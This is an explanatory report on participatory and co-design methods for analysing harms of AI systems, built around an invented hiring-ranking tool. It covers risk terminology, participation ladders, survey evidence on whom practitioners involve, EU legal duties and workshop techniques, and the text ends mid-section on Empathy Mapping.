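# Co-design and participatory methods in Responsible AI practice: who participates, how expertise is levelled, and what the evidence shows

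## What do co-design and participatory methods mean in the analysis of AI harms?

Co-design and participatory methods involve people who are not engineers in making or assessing a technology. Companies and public bodies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use them mostly as part of Responsible AI (RAI). RAI covers the work of finding, judging and reducing the harms an AI system may cause, and the roles and procedures an organisation sets up for that work. The methods range from a single workshop to arrangements under which a community runs a project itself. Participants include the company's own employees and people who had not heard of the company before its software rejected their application for a loan or a job.

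In an invented case, a company with 900 employees and several thousand job applications a year plans a tool that reads each application and ranks the applicants. The tool's developers, two machine-learning engineers and a data scientist, intend to train the model on ten years of the company's own hiring records. The non-technical staff on the project are a product manager, an interface designer, an employment lawyer and someone from the support team. The recruiters have no technical training either, but they count as users here because they will work from the ranked list every day. The applicants are affected non-users. They will never open the tool, and most will not know that it exists.

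The case is ordinary, but employment is one of eight high-risk areas of use under the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025). *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) lists discriminatory screening by automated hiring systems among the documented harms of AI.

### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is damage or loss to somebody, as when a qualified woman gets no interview and so has no chance of the job. Safety engineers distinguish the harm from what produces it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their AI is safe, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. Suppose most of the people the company hired in the past were men. That skew in the training records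 is a hazard. The hazardous event occurs when the model ranks a woman's application below an equally good one from a man, and the harm follows if the recruiter stops reading before reaching hers. These distinctions are useful in practice because the company could step in at any of these points.

The meaning of "hazard" varies between sources. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incidents" for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential ones, so its "hazard" covers the danger as a whole and not just its source.

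The kinds of harm that count also vary, and this matters more. Safety engineering developed around physical and environmental damage, and has recently added some psychological harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a hazard in which a language model's output encodes bias against some groups, but the risk rating depends on physical or mental injury to several people. A rejected applicant may have no such injury. The AI Act covers a wider range of harms. Its list of "serious incidents", on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes breaches of the law that protects fundamental rights, as well as death and damage to property. A harm analysis of the hiring tool needs this wider sense, or it would find almost no harms.

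*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two standard definitions of risk. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people, and the AI Act follows this pattern. Under the ISO 31000 definition, the objectives at stake for the hiring tool are most naturally the company's. A lawsuit is then clearly a risk, but an applicant's lost wages are a risk only to the extent that the company has made preventing them an objective.

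The same distinction applies to mitigation. Ziosi and colleagues use the word only for measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. They exclude transferring or accepting risk, both of which ISO 31000 allows as "treatment". Insurance against discrimination claims would not count as mitigation, because it would protect the company but not the applicant. A rule that a recruiter must read the lowest-ranked applications might count.

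A stakeholder is any person or group with something to gain or lose from the system. Recruiters are direct stakeholders because they operate it, while applicants are indirect stakeholders who may well have more to lose.

### What a finished harm analysis contains

A harm analysis is a structured attempt to list whom an AI system could harm, how, how badly and how probably, and what anyone could do about it. An impact assessment is a larger document that includes this analysis and also records benefits. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) divides an impact assessment into five sections. The first covers the system's intended use, its components, its data and test results, and the team. The intended use names the purpose, the technical capability, the sector, the "AI user" who deploys and manages the system,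 and the "AI subject" whom it affects. In hiring, for example, the company would be the AI user and the applicants the AI subjects. The second section lists the risks, each with a likelihood and a level, which the team marks as high, medium or low. The third and fourth cover mitigations and benefits, and the fifth covers governance, including who is accountable for the system and how to reach them.

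The harm analysis proper is the middle of this. Part of the hiring company's might look as follows, with invented ratings.

| Who bears the harm | Hazard | Harm | Likelihood / severity | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women applying for technical posts | Past hires in the training data were mostly men | Qualified applicants get no interview | High / high | Compare ranks by sex before launch; drop data that stand in for sex |
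| Applicants who took years out to care for a relative | The model treats a gap in employment as a weakness | Rejection for a reason unrelated to the job | Medium / high | Remove gaps from the model's input |
| Applicants with an unusual file format | The software misreads the file | A good application lands at the bottom unread | Low / high | Send unreadable files to a recruiter |
| Recruiters | The list gives no reasons | They must defend decisions they cannot explain | High / medium | Show the main grounds for each rank |

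The table starts from the people who bear the harm. Bogucka and colleagues instead sort risks by whether they arise in the technical parts, in people's interactions with the system, or in society at large. They chose this because practitioners struggled to imagine realistic risks for each stakeholder in turn. It is a sensible concession to the people who must complete the form, but it may also have a drawback, since a team can now finish the risk section without picturing any particular applicant.

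Filling in a table like this is one step in a longer process, which Ziosi and colleagues divide into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During planning, the organisation decides which stakeholders to approach and how much risk it will accept. During evaluation, it decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable and whether to deploy. If the company invites an applicant only to help fill in the table, the applicant has no part in deciding how much risk is acceptable or whether to deploy.

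### From Scandinavian unions to design workshops

People have demanded a share in those larger decisions for some fifty years. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design to projects that researchers and Scandinavian trade unions ran together in the late 1970s. Computers had already taken over some routine factory and office work, and automation was now reaching nursing and jobs that required training or craftsmanship. Workers feared that it would replace them or leave them with less skilled jobs. They claimed a democratic right to shape the tools that were changing their work, and they set up procedures for doing so. Elmqvist and colleagues add that workers with this kind of influence resisted change less, though they write from within the participatory design tradition.

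Two ideas from that period still shape the practice. The first is mutual learning, in which designers study how people currently do their work while those people learn what the technology could do. The second is to think of a computer as a tool used by a skilled worker, whereas the dominant view at the time treated the worker as one part of a whole system. In the early 1980s, participatory design developed alongside a critique of the AI of the day. Expert systems were supposed to capture a specialist's knowledge in software, but the critics doubted that human expertise could be captured this way.

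Co-design is closely related to participatory design. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) describe it as creative cooperation between stakeholders and designers across the whole design process, typically without the explicit politics of participatory design. It also tends to focus on a particular product, while participatory design may also address the workplace or institution around the product. The two can look alike in practice because their techniques overlap, but for Elmqvist and colleagues they differ in what the techniques are for. The hiring company is doing co-design if it asks its recruiters to sketch the screen on which the ranked list will appear. A union bargaining over whether software should rank applicants at all, and who may overrule it, is much closer to what the Scandinavian projects had in mind.

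### Degrees of say

The usual scale for measuring such differences comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) examined how officials involved poor residents in federal urban renewal, anti-poverty and "Model Cities" programmes. She equated participation with citizen power and arranged the practices she saw on a ladder of eight rungs.

The bottom two rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation and therapy, which she called non-participation because officials try to win residents over or "cure" them. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism. Residents hear about the plan, give opinions on it, or get a few seats on a board that can outvote them. Residents have real power only on the top three rungs. In a partnership, they negotiate with officials. Under delegated power they hold most of the seats, and under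 citizen control they run the programme.

One of her examples could have come from a meeting about an algorithm. In Providence, Rhode Island, residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white discussed where to put six playgrounds for small children. When black representatives pointed out that the plan put four in the white district, the city official gave a long technical explanation about costs per square foot and available land. Most residents did not follow the jargon and endorsed the plan, so the official never had to refuse them anything. Observers from a federal agency thought that fairer options existed within the budget.

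Arnstein accepted that the lower rungs of her ladder can change a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed lessons in how to shop because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that those storekeepers also gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead of offering lessons. This consultation worked, but consultation remains a token rung because nothing obliges planners to act on what they hear. Critics of AI projects now use the term "participation-washing" for activities that serve mainly to legitimise decisions already made or to extract free work.

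Arnstein acknowledged the limits of her ladder of citizen participation. Neither residents nor officials are a uniform group, and real programmes might need 150 rungs. The ladder also leaves out obstacles to participation, including racism and paternalism among officials, poor communities' lack of technical knowledge, and the difficulty of organising a group that truly represents them.

For AI, Delgado and colleagues reduce the scale to four modes. Organisers may consult stakeholders by collecting their preferences, include them in deliberation over options that somebody else has defined, or collaborate with them on new designs. Or stakeholders own the process, and decide how it runs as well as what comes out of it. Examples are easiest to find at the low end. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, applied the modes to large general-purpose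 models of the kind behind chatbots:

- **Consult.** Paid raters compare two of a model's answers and mark the better one. Developers then train the model on these ratings, towards goals that the developers have set.
- **Include.** In red teaming, outside experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. The work reaches this mode when they also discuss their findings with the developers.
- **Collaborate.** UbuntuAI, an exploratory project, has African artists help to create a dataset of their own work that others can license, with a scheme for paying them. Suresh and colleagues say that it touches this mode.
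- **Own.** Large models supply no clear case. Delgado and colleagues mention collectives of African language-technology researchers who design and evaluate systems for their own communities. Elmqvist and colleagues cite participatory research that produced machine translation for over 30 African languages, partly through contributors without formal training. Neither paper assigns this work to a mode, but it seems the nearest fit.

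Delgado and colleagues ask four questions about each project: why participation is needed, what is on the table, who is involved and what form participation takes. The answers can fall in different modes, so a whole project may not fit neatly into one. Red teamers, for example, may deliberate with developers but have no vote on what the developers change, so Suresh and colleagues rate the stakes of red teaming as consultation only. Delgado and colleagues also do not treat ownership as the proper goal of every project, which sets them somewhat apart from Arnstein.

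It is hard to tell the level of participation from a method's name. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) points out that scenario building, the writing of short narratives about possible futures, can serve at all four levels. For example, the company could use a story about an applicant whom the hiring tool ranks last. It could ask jobseekers to rate how fair the outcome seems, or to debate three fixed designs in light of the story. It could invite them to write their own stories and draft new designs from those. Or it could give a jobseekers' association the budget for the whole exercise and the right to cancel the tool.

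### Three activities that share a name

When a company calls its approach to AI harms "co-designed", it may mean that practitioners helped write its harm-analysis form, that a mixed group used the form, or that people outside engineering helped shape the AI system. Published studies are ambiguous in the same way, and the kind of evidence differs for each activity.

Bogucka and colleagues reviewed their report template with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts in individual half-hour sessions, revising it after each batch of sessions until the fifth version raised no significant new problems. Another eight practitioners and five experts then rated a completed report. Their ratings help show whether professionals find the template complete and adaptable. They cannot show whether a group using it would notice more harms, because the researchers completed the report themselves from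 two practitioners' answers.

*AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) involved practitioners both in shaping a tool and in using it to find harms. The researchers interviewed eight practitioners to inform the design of a web tool for planning AI systems and spotting harms. They then tested it with 18 other people in six teams, each with one developer, one product manager and one interface designer. The developer drafted a plan, and the other two searched it for harms. This tested what people find with the tool, but the systems existed only on paper, so the study could not show whether finding a harm would have changed a product. Every participant, including those described as non-technical, had already worked on AI products in industry. The people whom the systems would affect were represented only by personas, which are short descriptions of invented stakeholders, and a language model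 simulated their reactions.

Shaping the system itself is a separate task. Mushkani and colleagues cite WeBuildAI and Project Dorian as projects where repeated rounds of feedback influenced the outcome. They also use "co-design" more narrowly than most, for one of five phases they think citizens, specialists and technologists should share. It follows "co-framing", in which these groups define the problem together. By that standard, a co-design process that begins after the company has settled on a ranking tool has missed the co-framing phase.

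So the hiring company could do well at one of these and fail at another. Its lawyer and product manager might help write an excellent form, and a mixed group might use it to find thirty harms, but the engineers might still release the model unchanged. Or a few applicants, with no form at all, might persuade the engineers not to penalise gaps in employment.

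## Why involve people without technical training, and who takes part in practice?

Many organisations advise companies to involve people other than engineers in developing AI, even though engineers would probably finish a hiring tool sooner without consulting applicants or recruiters. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) examined 56 guidance documents from 29 such organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization, Amnesty International and the Alan Turing Institute, to find out what they hope to gain from this involvement. The researchers left out guidance from companies so that they could compare the stated aims with what companies do.

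### Five expected benefits

Kallina and colleagues sorted the reasons into five benefits and counted the organisations supporting each one. The counts measure how widely guidance writers agree, not whether participation delivers these benefits. Showing that it does would require a different kind of evidence for each benefit.

**Shared decision power** (26 organisations). People whose lives a system affects should help decide what it is for and where its use should stop. Confirming this benefit would require a decision that differed from the developer's plan because of what participants wanted. For example, a company might plan to rank all applicants, but use the tool only to sort applications by type of job after a jobseekers' association objects. Minutes of their meetings would be good evidence of this influence, but participants' satisfaction with the meetings would not, since people can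 enjoy a discussion that doesn't affect the decision.

**Better understanding of context** (26). People who know the setting know facts that developers don't, and they can turn a principle such as fairness into something specific. Kallina and colleagues cite research on machine learning in clinics, where most problems at deployment came from a poor fit with clinicians' needs and existing routines. The best test of this benefit would be whether tools built with such advice had fewer problems of fit after launch than similar tools built without it. A weaker but much easier test is whether participants tell the team something new about the setting that turns out to be true. For instance, someone in support may know that many applicants photograph a paper CV with their phone.

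**Better anticipation of risks** (22) is the benefit that harm analysis depends on. The argument is that people with different experiences foresee different harms, and that members of marginalised groups are more likely to spot discrimination. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) also assert that participation helps to anticipate harms early in *Which Humans?*, a position paper for the Computing Research Association, but they offer examples rather than data. One is HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website, whose users in 2013 struggled with confusing navigation and unexplained insurance terms. Tests with a varied group of applicants could have revealed these problems, as they say, but such cases are easy to pick once the failure is known. A proper test would have groups with and without affected people list the possible harms of the same system, and then compare their lists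 with the harms that later occurred. The length of a list proves little by itself, because any group can add improbable harms.

**Public understanding and trust** (16). Participation is supposed to show people how a system works and who makes decisions about it, so that they can judge how far to trust it. Evidence for this would have to come from the wider public as well as the few participants. It would also have to show that people trust good systems more than faulty ones. If taking part made people trust a faulty hiring tool as much as a sound one, the company would benefit and the applicants might be worse off.

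**Public scrutiny** (15). Outsiders can audit a system and report harms after launch. The campaign group Access Now wants such reports to be able to trigger investigations by enforcement bodies. Good evidence that this works would be a documented case in which outsiders found a fault the company had missed or ignored, and the company then corrected or withdrew the system.

Non-technical staff can do a lot to help a company understand context and anticipate risks, but only to the extent that they know how applicants live. Involving a product manager or a company lawyer does not give applicants a share in decisions or bring in the public. A company that involves only its own staff can therefore gain at most two of the five benefits.

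### What practitioners in industry report

To compare the guidance with practice, Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 AI practitioners online and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. Most survey questions were about one system the respondent had worked on, which keeps the answers closer to what happened than general questions about attitudes would.

Among outside participants, respondents had most often involved end users (58%), followed by domain experts (23%). Only 11% had involved affected non-users, although 32% said their system affected such people. Just 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it.

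These figures do not show whether the respondents who expected to affect a group also involved it. The appendix gives a further breakdown in percentages, converted below to numbers of respondents.

| Group | Respondents who expected to affect it | Of these, how many involved it | Involved it without expecting to affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users | 97 | 60 | 15 of 33 |
| Affected non-users | 42 | 6 | 8 of 88 |
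| General public | 37 | 3 | 2 of 93 |

Of the 42 respondents who expected their system to affect non-users, 36 had involved none of them. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether respondents were more likely to involve a group if they expected to affect it. They found no significant difference for any of the three groups and concluded that impact and involvement are independent. I think the numbers are too small to support that conclusion.

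In all three groups, involvement was more common where respondents expected an effect, and with only three or six positive cases, a test can easily miss a real difference. The finding that involvement was low is more reliable. The last column also suggests that some respondents read the categories loosely, since eight had involved "affected non-users" without saying that their system affected any.

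The most common reasons for involving people were commercial. Respondents wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) or concerns (52%), make the product more usable (48%) or meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 28% mentioned legal requirements, but those who did ranked them second among their reasons. Fewer respondents wanted to build public trust (14%) or give agency to the people affected (11%). The guidance lists both as benefits, but respondents who chose reasons of this kind ranked them lowest.

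Respondents most often said that the development team (44%), senior executives (35%) or the legal team (35%) decided whom to involve and how widely. They named ethics leads (14%) and user researchers (9%), who study the people who use a product, less often. The legal team was also the group inside the company that respondents involved most often. The non-technical staff who take part are thus often responsible for protecting the company from liability. They may well spot a discrimination claim before an engineer does, but they have less reason to look for harms that couldn't lead to a lawsuit.

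Involvement also tends to come late. The main methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually happen after the team has settled a system's purpose and main features. Eight of the ten interviewees confirmed that most outside involvement took place at later stages. None had worked out a system's objective with its intended users or affected non-users. Nearly all had received the objective from their own management or a customer's, and only three had involved outsiders in checking whether it was worth pursuing. In the hiring company, recruiters would try out the ranked list and comment on its layout months after the decision to rank applicants.

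Only 5% of respondents had used any method that involves the public, and 7% had used facilitating tools. These tools presumably include the workshop templates and card sets that researchers design for practitioners, so few respondents had used such aids.

### Conflicts with management

Ignorance of good methods only partly explains this. Eight of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed said stakeholders' input could conflict with the company's commercial interests. Seven said it could conflict with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues, some of whom had careers tied to a particular idea. One interviewee, in a technical role at a large software company, had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group, but management responded only to the prospect of bad press. The same person described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

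Nearly half of the interviewees said the hard part came after they had consulted people, when they had to persuade colleagues to act on the results. In the survey, 23% named the company's attitude as a barrier. Better workshop materials would do little to solve either problem.

Kallina and colleagues also estimated how much current practice contributes to each of the five benefits. They rated the contribution as very low for shared power and public trust, low for public scrutiny, and medium for understanding context and anticipating risks, though the medium ratings apply only to stakeholders who matter commercially. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but the pattern makes sense because a company has a commercial reason to learn how recruiters work and where it might be sued, and much less reason to let applicants make decisions.

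The sample limits how far these results generalise. Ninety-nine of the 130 respondents came through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and the rest came through LinkedIn, Twitter and Reddit. Prolific could not filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers filtered for skills such as coding and then asked about AI experience in the survey. Of the respondents, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe, and 78% had worked on AI for three years or less. The interviewees were survey respondents who volunteered, and nine of them were men.

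The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people interested in the subject. Kallina and colleagues expect that a less interested sample would report even less involvement. But the answers could also understate involvement, because a junior developer may not know whom another department consulted. About two thirds of the systems were for internal use at the respondent's organisation or a customer's, where consulting the general public may seem less relevant. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for the industry as a whole, but the gap between users and non-users is so wide that these biases are unlikely to account for all of it.

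### Why public projects look different

Records of participatory projects show almost the opposite timing. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects and the stages at which people took part in them. A project could count under several stages.

| Stage | Projects with recorded participation |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
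| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Participants helped to formulate the problem in 65% of these projects, whereas none of Kallina and colleagues' ten interviewees had set an objective together with users or non-users. The two findings are compatible because the survey covered systems with and without participation, while the atlas contains only projects that qualify as participatory. The atlas therefore cannot show how common participation is.

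The atlas's entry rules widen the difference, because Mushkani admits a project only if public documents describe a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline practitioners to influence decisions. User testing without such influence does not qualify, so the usability tests that dominate in the survey would mostly fall outside the atlas, however common they are.

The atlas also concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work, and universities, non-profit organisations and partnerships between them lead many of the projects. These organisers may start from a problem that a community brought to them, and they often have to tell funders or the public how they involved people. A company testing a hiring tool has little reason to publish anything about it. Language also affects which projects appear, since the searches relied mainly on English and German sources. The United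 States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the 131 projects. Mushkani warns against reading the atlas as a census and gives 25 records the lowest of three evidence grades.

Few projects record participation in model training or development, even among those selected because they were participatory. Perhaps these stages require too much technical skill, or perhaps project websites rarely describe them. Either way, people who help define a problem usually seem to depend on engineers to implement their wishes in the model. For example, if applicants persuaded the hiring company to ignore gaps in employment, an engineer would still have to find every input that the model could use to infer a gap, including the dates of earlier jobs.

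### How organisers find participants

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) studied how 37 participatory AI projects recruited participants and interviewed five researchers about their experience. They sought varied projects and stopped adding them when new ones no longer revealed new ways of recruiting. Their counts therefore show a range of practices, but another selection could give different proportions.

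The projects most often recruited people who would use the system (24 projects) or who created data for it, for instance by labelling images (23). Seventeen recruited collaborators. Even here, fewer than half of the projects (14) recruited decision subjects, the people about whom a system makes or informs decisions, such as the applicants. One team that built a tool for healthcare workers left out patients, whose relationship to the tool was more indirect.

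Counting data labelling as participation also changes when people appear to take part. Kim and colleagues include ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, among their projects. In their collection, people take part more often in dataset development and deployment than in problem formulation, the reverse of the order in Mushkani's atlas. Someone paid to label photographs contributes to an AI system but has no obvious say over its purpose.

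Researchers or practitioners started recruitment in 24 projects, and participants did so in five. In four, the two roles were not clearly separate, as when community members ran the research themselves. For six projects, Kim and colleagues could not tell who had started recruitment for at least one group. Some projects fall into more than one category.

Most often, projects recruited through an existing organisation, such as an advocacy group, a university or a social service provider; 22 did so. Seventeen advertised through media and public places, including mailing lists, social networks, radio, bus stops and loudspeaker announcements. Ten used personal networks and six used events. Recruiting through an organisation saves time and may reassure people who distrust a company or university, but it also gives the organisation some control over who takes part. If the hiring company asked a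 jobseekers' charity for ten volunteers, it would meet people who use the charity and get on with its staff, but probably not someone who applies for jobs at night between two shifts.

All five researchers interviewed relied heavily on personal networks. One, who works at a non-profit, often approached strangers to avoid talking only to the same people with the same interests. Such approaches frequently fail. Another interviewee described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting any collaborations. A third interviewee had left out a whole group because administrative obstacles, including ethics approval, might have added years to the study. That researcher later regretted it and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

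Money and trust are further obstacles. Community organisations need payment for their staff as well as for participants, and researchers found this work harder to fund than projects in areas such as defence. People may also judge researchers by what their university has done in the neighbourhood before. The five interviewees were professional contacts of the authors, and none spoke for a community group, so the explanations for why people refuse to take part come only from those they turned down.

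Published accounts often leave out details of recruitment. The study's tables show that 20 of the 37 projects did not document how they recruited at least one group. Papers seldom mention refusals and unanswered emails, although the interviewees had plenty to say about them. These gaps make it hard to judge whom the participants represent. For example, a company may report that it "worked with a jobseekers' charity" without mentioning that thirty other charities declined. Kim and colleagues recommend that researchers record failed approaches, the personal contacts they used and the source of their funding.

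### What law and standards require in late 2026

Regulation seems to be associated with wider involvement, though not necessarily of the people affected. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, 59% of respondents whose systems were for regulated industries had involved a legal or compliance team, against 29% of the others. For external risk assessors, the figures were 17% and 2%. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Respondents whose systems were for regulated industries also involved affected non-users more often (17% against 5%), but this difference was no longer significant after the correction.

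The EU's AI Act requires informing people and assessing risks, and it encourages participation, but it imposes no general duty to consult the people a system affects. Under Article 26, employers must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. On Arnstein's ladder, this is informing, one rung below consultation. Article 26 also entitles people to know when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, which would cover the applicants.

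Workers may have stronger rights under other laws. The European Commission's *Recital 92* page confirms that the Act does not change existing duties to inform or consult workers, including those under Directive 2002/14/EC. That directive defines consultation as an exchange of views and dialogue, and covers decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. The company's recruiters might have a right to be consulted about the ranking tool through their representatives, depending on national law and how much the tool changes their jobs. The applicants have no such right because they do not work for the company.

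Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that this duty applies when public authorities use high-risk systems, or when anyone uses them to evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices. A city council that used such a system to rank job applicants would have to carry out the assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected and the risks to them. Recital 96 adds that deployers "could" involve representatives of those groups where appropriate, so the council could complete its assessment without speaking to any applicants.

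Neither article applies to the hiring tool yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For high-risk systems that form part of regulated products, the obligations apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* page.

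Article 95 explicitly mentions participation, but it concerns voluntary codes of conduct, which companies can decline to sign without breaking any rule. EU and national authorities are to encourage these codes, which may include promoting stakeholders' participation in the design of AI systems. Kallina and colleagues quote this passage as an example of the high-level requirements in AI regulation, which makes it sound stronger than it is.

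The closest thing to a duty to consult applicants is Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. When a company must assess the impact of processing personal data, the article requires it to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". That qualification leaves the company considerable room to decide that consulting applicants would be inappropriate.

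The main standards are voluntary, although a customer could make them binding through a contract. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations collect and consider feedback from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system. An employee from another department could count as outside the team, so a company might comply without hearing from people the system affects, such as applicants. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society.

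Kallina and colleagues suggest using the law to change companies' incentives, through a mandatory impact assessment at the very start of development. In it, a company would report how it had agreed on the system's objective with affected communities. For example, a company hiring staff would have to talk to applicants before deciding to rank them, and explain how it had chosen the people it talked to.

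## How is a harm-analysis workshop run?

In a workshop on AI harms, people usually produce ideas, sort them, and then decide what to do about them. Alex Osborn identified these three stages in brainstorming. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, followed this order in 15 workshops with 82 people, some of whom had help from an AI tool. Their participants only role-played developers; a company with a real product also has work to do before and after these stages.

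### Before the session

The organiser first writes down which decision the workshop can still affect, so that participants know whether they can reject the ranking or only comment on the list's layout. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) studied how three company teams and one activist group talked about AI ethics. The company teams felt able to influence how to build a system but much less able to question what to build, so their usual discussions narrowed to technical fixes. If nobody states such limits in advance, an applicant may learn of them only when someone calls their objection "out of scope".

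The timing of a workshop determines how much of the system can still be changed. The Software Engineering Institute's *Impact Assessment / Harms Analysis Templates* (2023), a set of slides for the US Department of Defense, places the first assessment before or early in development, with further assessments throughout operation.

The next step is to invite participants. Govers and colleagues put four to seven people in each group, because a smaller group may think too narrowly and a few people dominate a larger one while the rest wait. Every group had at least two people with a computer science background. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and posters in Cambridge, Oxford and London, and everyone who came had at least a bachelor's degree. If the hiring company recruited this way, it would probably miss people who apply for warehouse jobs straight from school.

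Each participant received £20 for an hour and three quarters, or about £11.40 an hour. That may not cover lost wages and train fare for someone who gives up a shift to attend. The invitation should state the fee, travel costs, the decision at stake, and who will see what participants say.

### From the description to the follow-up

The session opens with a description of the system's inputs, its outputs and who acts on them. The description has to be in plain language so that participants without technical training can follow it.

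The participants then map the stakeholders. The Software Engineering Institute's slides list the organisation, the end users, the people affected and the broader society. For the hiring tool, the broader society might include families who depend on an applicant's wages. The facilitator marks every stakeholder group that has nobody in the room, since the participants can only guess what its members would say.

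Everyone now writes ideas alone, one to a note. The European Commission's *Futures Wheel* worksheet allows five to ten minutes for this, then 20 minutes for the group to make sure everyone understands each note. Participants then group related notes and name the clusters. Vague notes need rewriting at this point. Govers and colleagues told their teams that "mental health" was too broad a risk for developers to act on, but that a chatbot's "sycophantic relationships" with its users was specific enough to suggest a remedy.

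Govers and colleagues had raters judge separately three questions that groups easily confuse: whether the system could plausibly cause a harm, how likely the harm is, and how severe it would be. The raters were outside annotators who worked in law or AI engineering, which suits an experiment. In a company workshop, the participants can rate each harm privately and then compare their ratings. A wide gap is worth discussing before anyone calculates an average, because the average can hide the disagreement. If the applicants rate a harm 5 for severity and the engineers rate it 2, the average of 3.5 matches neither group's rating.

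The next step is to identify mitigations. Govers and colleagues accepted measures taken by the company, public officials or users, who might, for instance, learn about the risks. Measures taken by users are of little use to job applicants, who can avoid the hiring tool only by not applying.

Each mitigation needs an owner and a date, because good discussions often lead to no action. One person whom Widder and colleagues interviewed said that turning a team's conversation into something it could act on had been "a consistent issue". The owner should have the authority to make the change and should agree to it in the session. Finally, the organiser tells the participants what the company changed, what it declined to change and why. This takes very little effort, and without it the applicants cannot know whether anyone used their advice.

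### The Futures Wheel

Participants can start writing ideas on a blank sheet or with a structured method. *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) describes one such method, which Glenn invented in 1971. It needs only pen and paper.

1. The group writes a change in the middle of the sheet. For the hiring tool, this could be "recruiters use the ranked list for every vacancy".
2. Around it, participants write the direct consequences. One might be that recruiters stop reading the applications at the bottom.
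3. The leader asks the group to forget the centre and treat each direct consequence as a new starting point. If recruiters stop reading the bottom of the list, nobody notices when the model underrates a good applicant.
4. A third ring repeats the question. If nobody notices, the company's records will show that it never hires low-ranked applicants, and engineers may later train a new model on those records.

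The last step leads back to the first, since the new model would learn to rank similar people low. Glenn considers finding such loops one of the method's strengths. His example is new roads that bring more drivers, then more congestion, and then more roads.

Bengston (2015) argues that second- and third-order consequences are less obvious than direct ones and may be the most important. For the same reason, the United Nations Development Programme's *Introduction to the Futures Wheel* recommends working with the outer rings when grouping the results. This is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that groups predict distant consequences correctly. Glenn himself warns that a wheel is no better than the judgement of the people who draw it. They may mistake a correlation for a cause, and the finished drawing gives little indication of how probable each consequence is.

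Participants can fill the rings in two ways. In the fast version, they write down everything and edit the wheel afterwards. In the slow version, they add a consequence only if everyone finds it plausible. The futurist Peter Wagschal called this the "rule of unanimity" and intended it to keep out wild speculation. Govers and colleagues adopted his rule.

Requiring unanimity has a serious drawback for harm analysis because it gives every participant a veto. Someone at one of the companies that Widder and colleagues studied described engineers who dismissed a concern with "that's an edge case, that's never going to happen". One such engineer could keep an applicant's experience off the sheet. The fast version seems safer, since the later ratings will show which ideas people doubt.

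The wheel also takes longer than it looks. On the European Commission's worksheet, each person adds one or two consequences in each of five categories: social, technological, economic, environmental and political. Six people could produce 60 notes for the first ring, and the group then keeps the two most interesting in each category. Two rings, a search for common themes and an optional round on risks take between 85 and 110 minutes in total. That leaves only 10 to 35 minutes of a two-hour session for ratings and mitigations, so a company would need to use fewer categories or hold two sessions.

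### Empathy Mapping

Empathy Mapping starts from a person instead of a change. The group picks one stakeholder and fills in six fields: what this person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues had each team do this twice, once for the stakeholder its members found easiest to relate to and once for the hardest. Teams could choose from four ready-made personas, edit them or invent their own.

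Suppose the group chooses a warehouse supervisor of 58 who has just lost his job.

- **Sees:** an advertisement that promises a quick decision.
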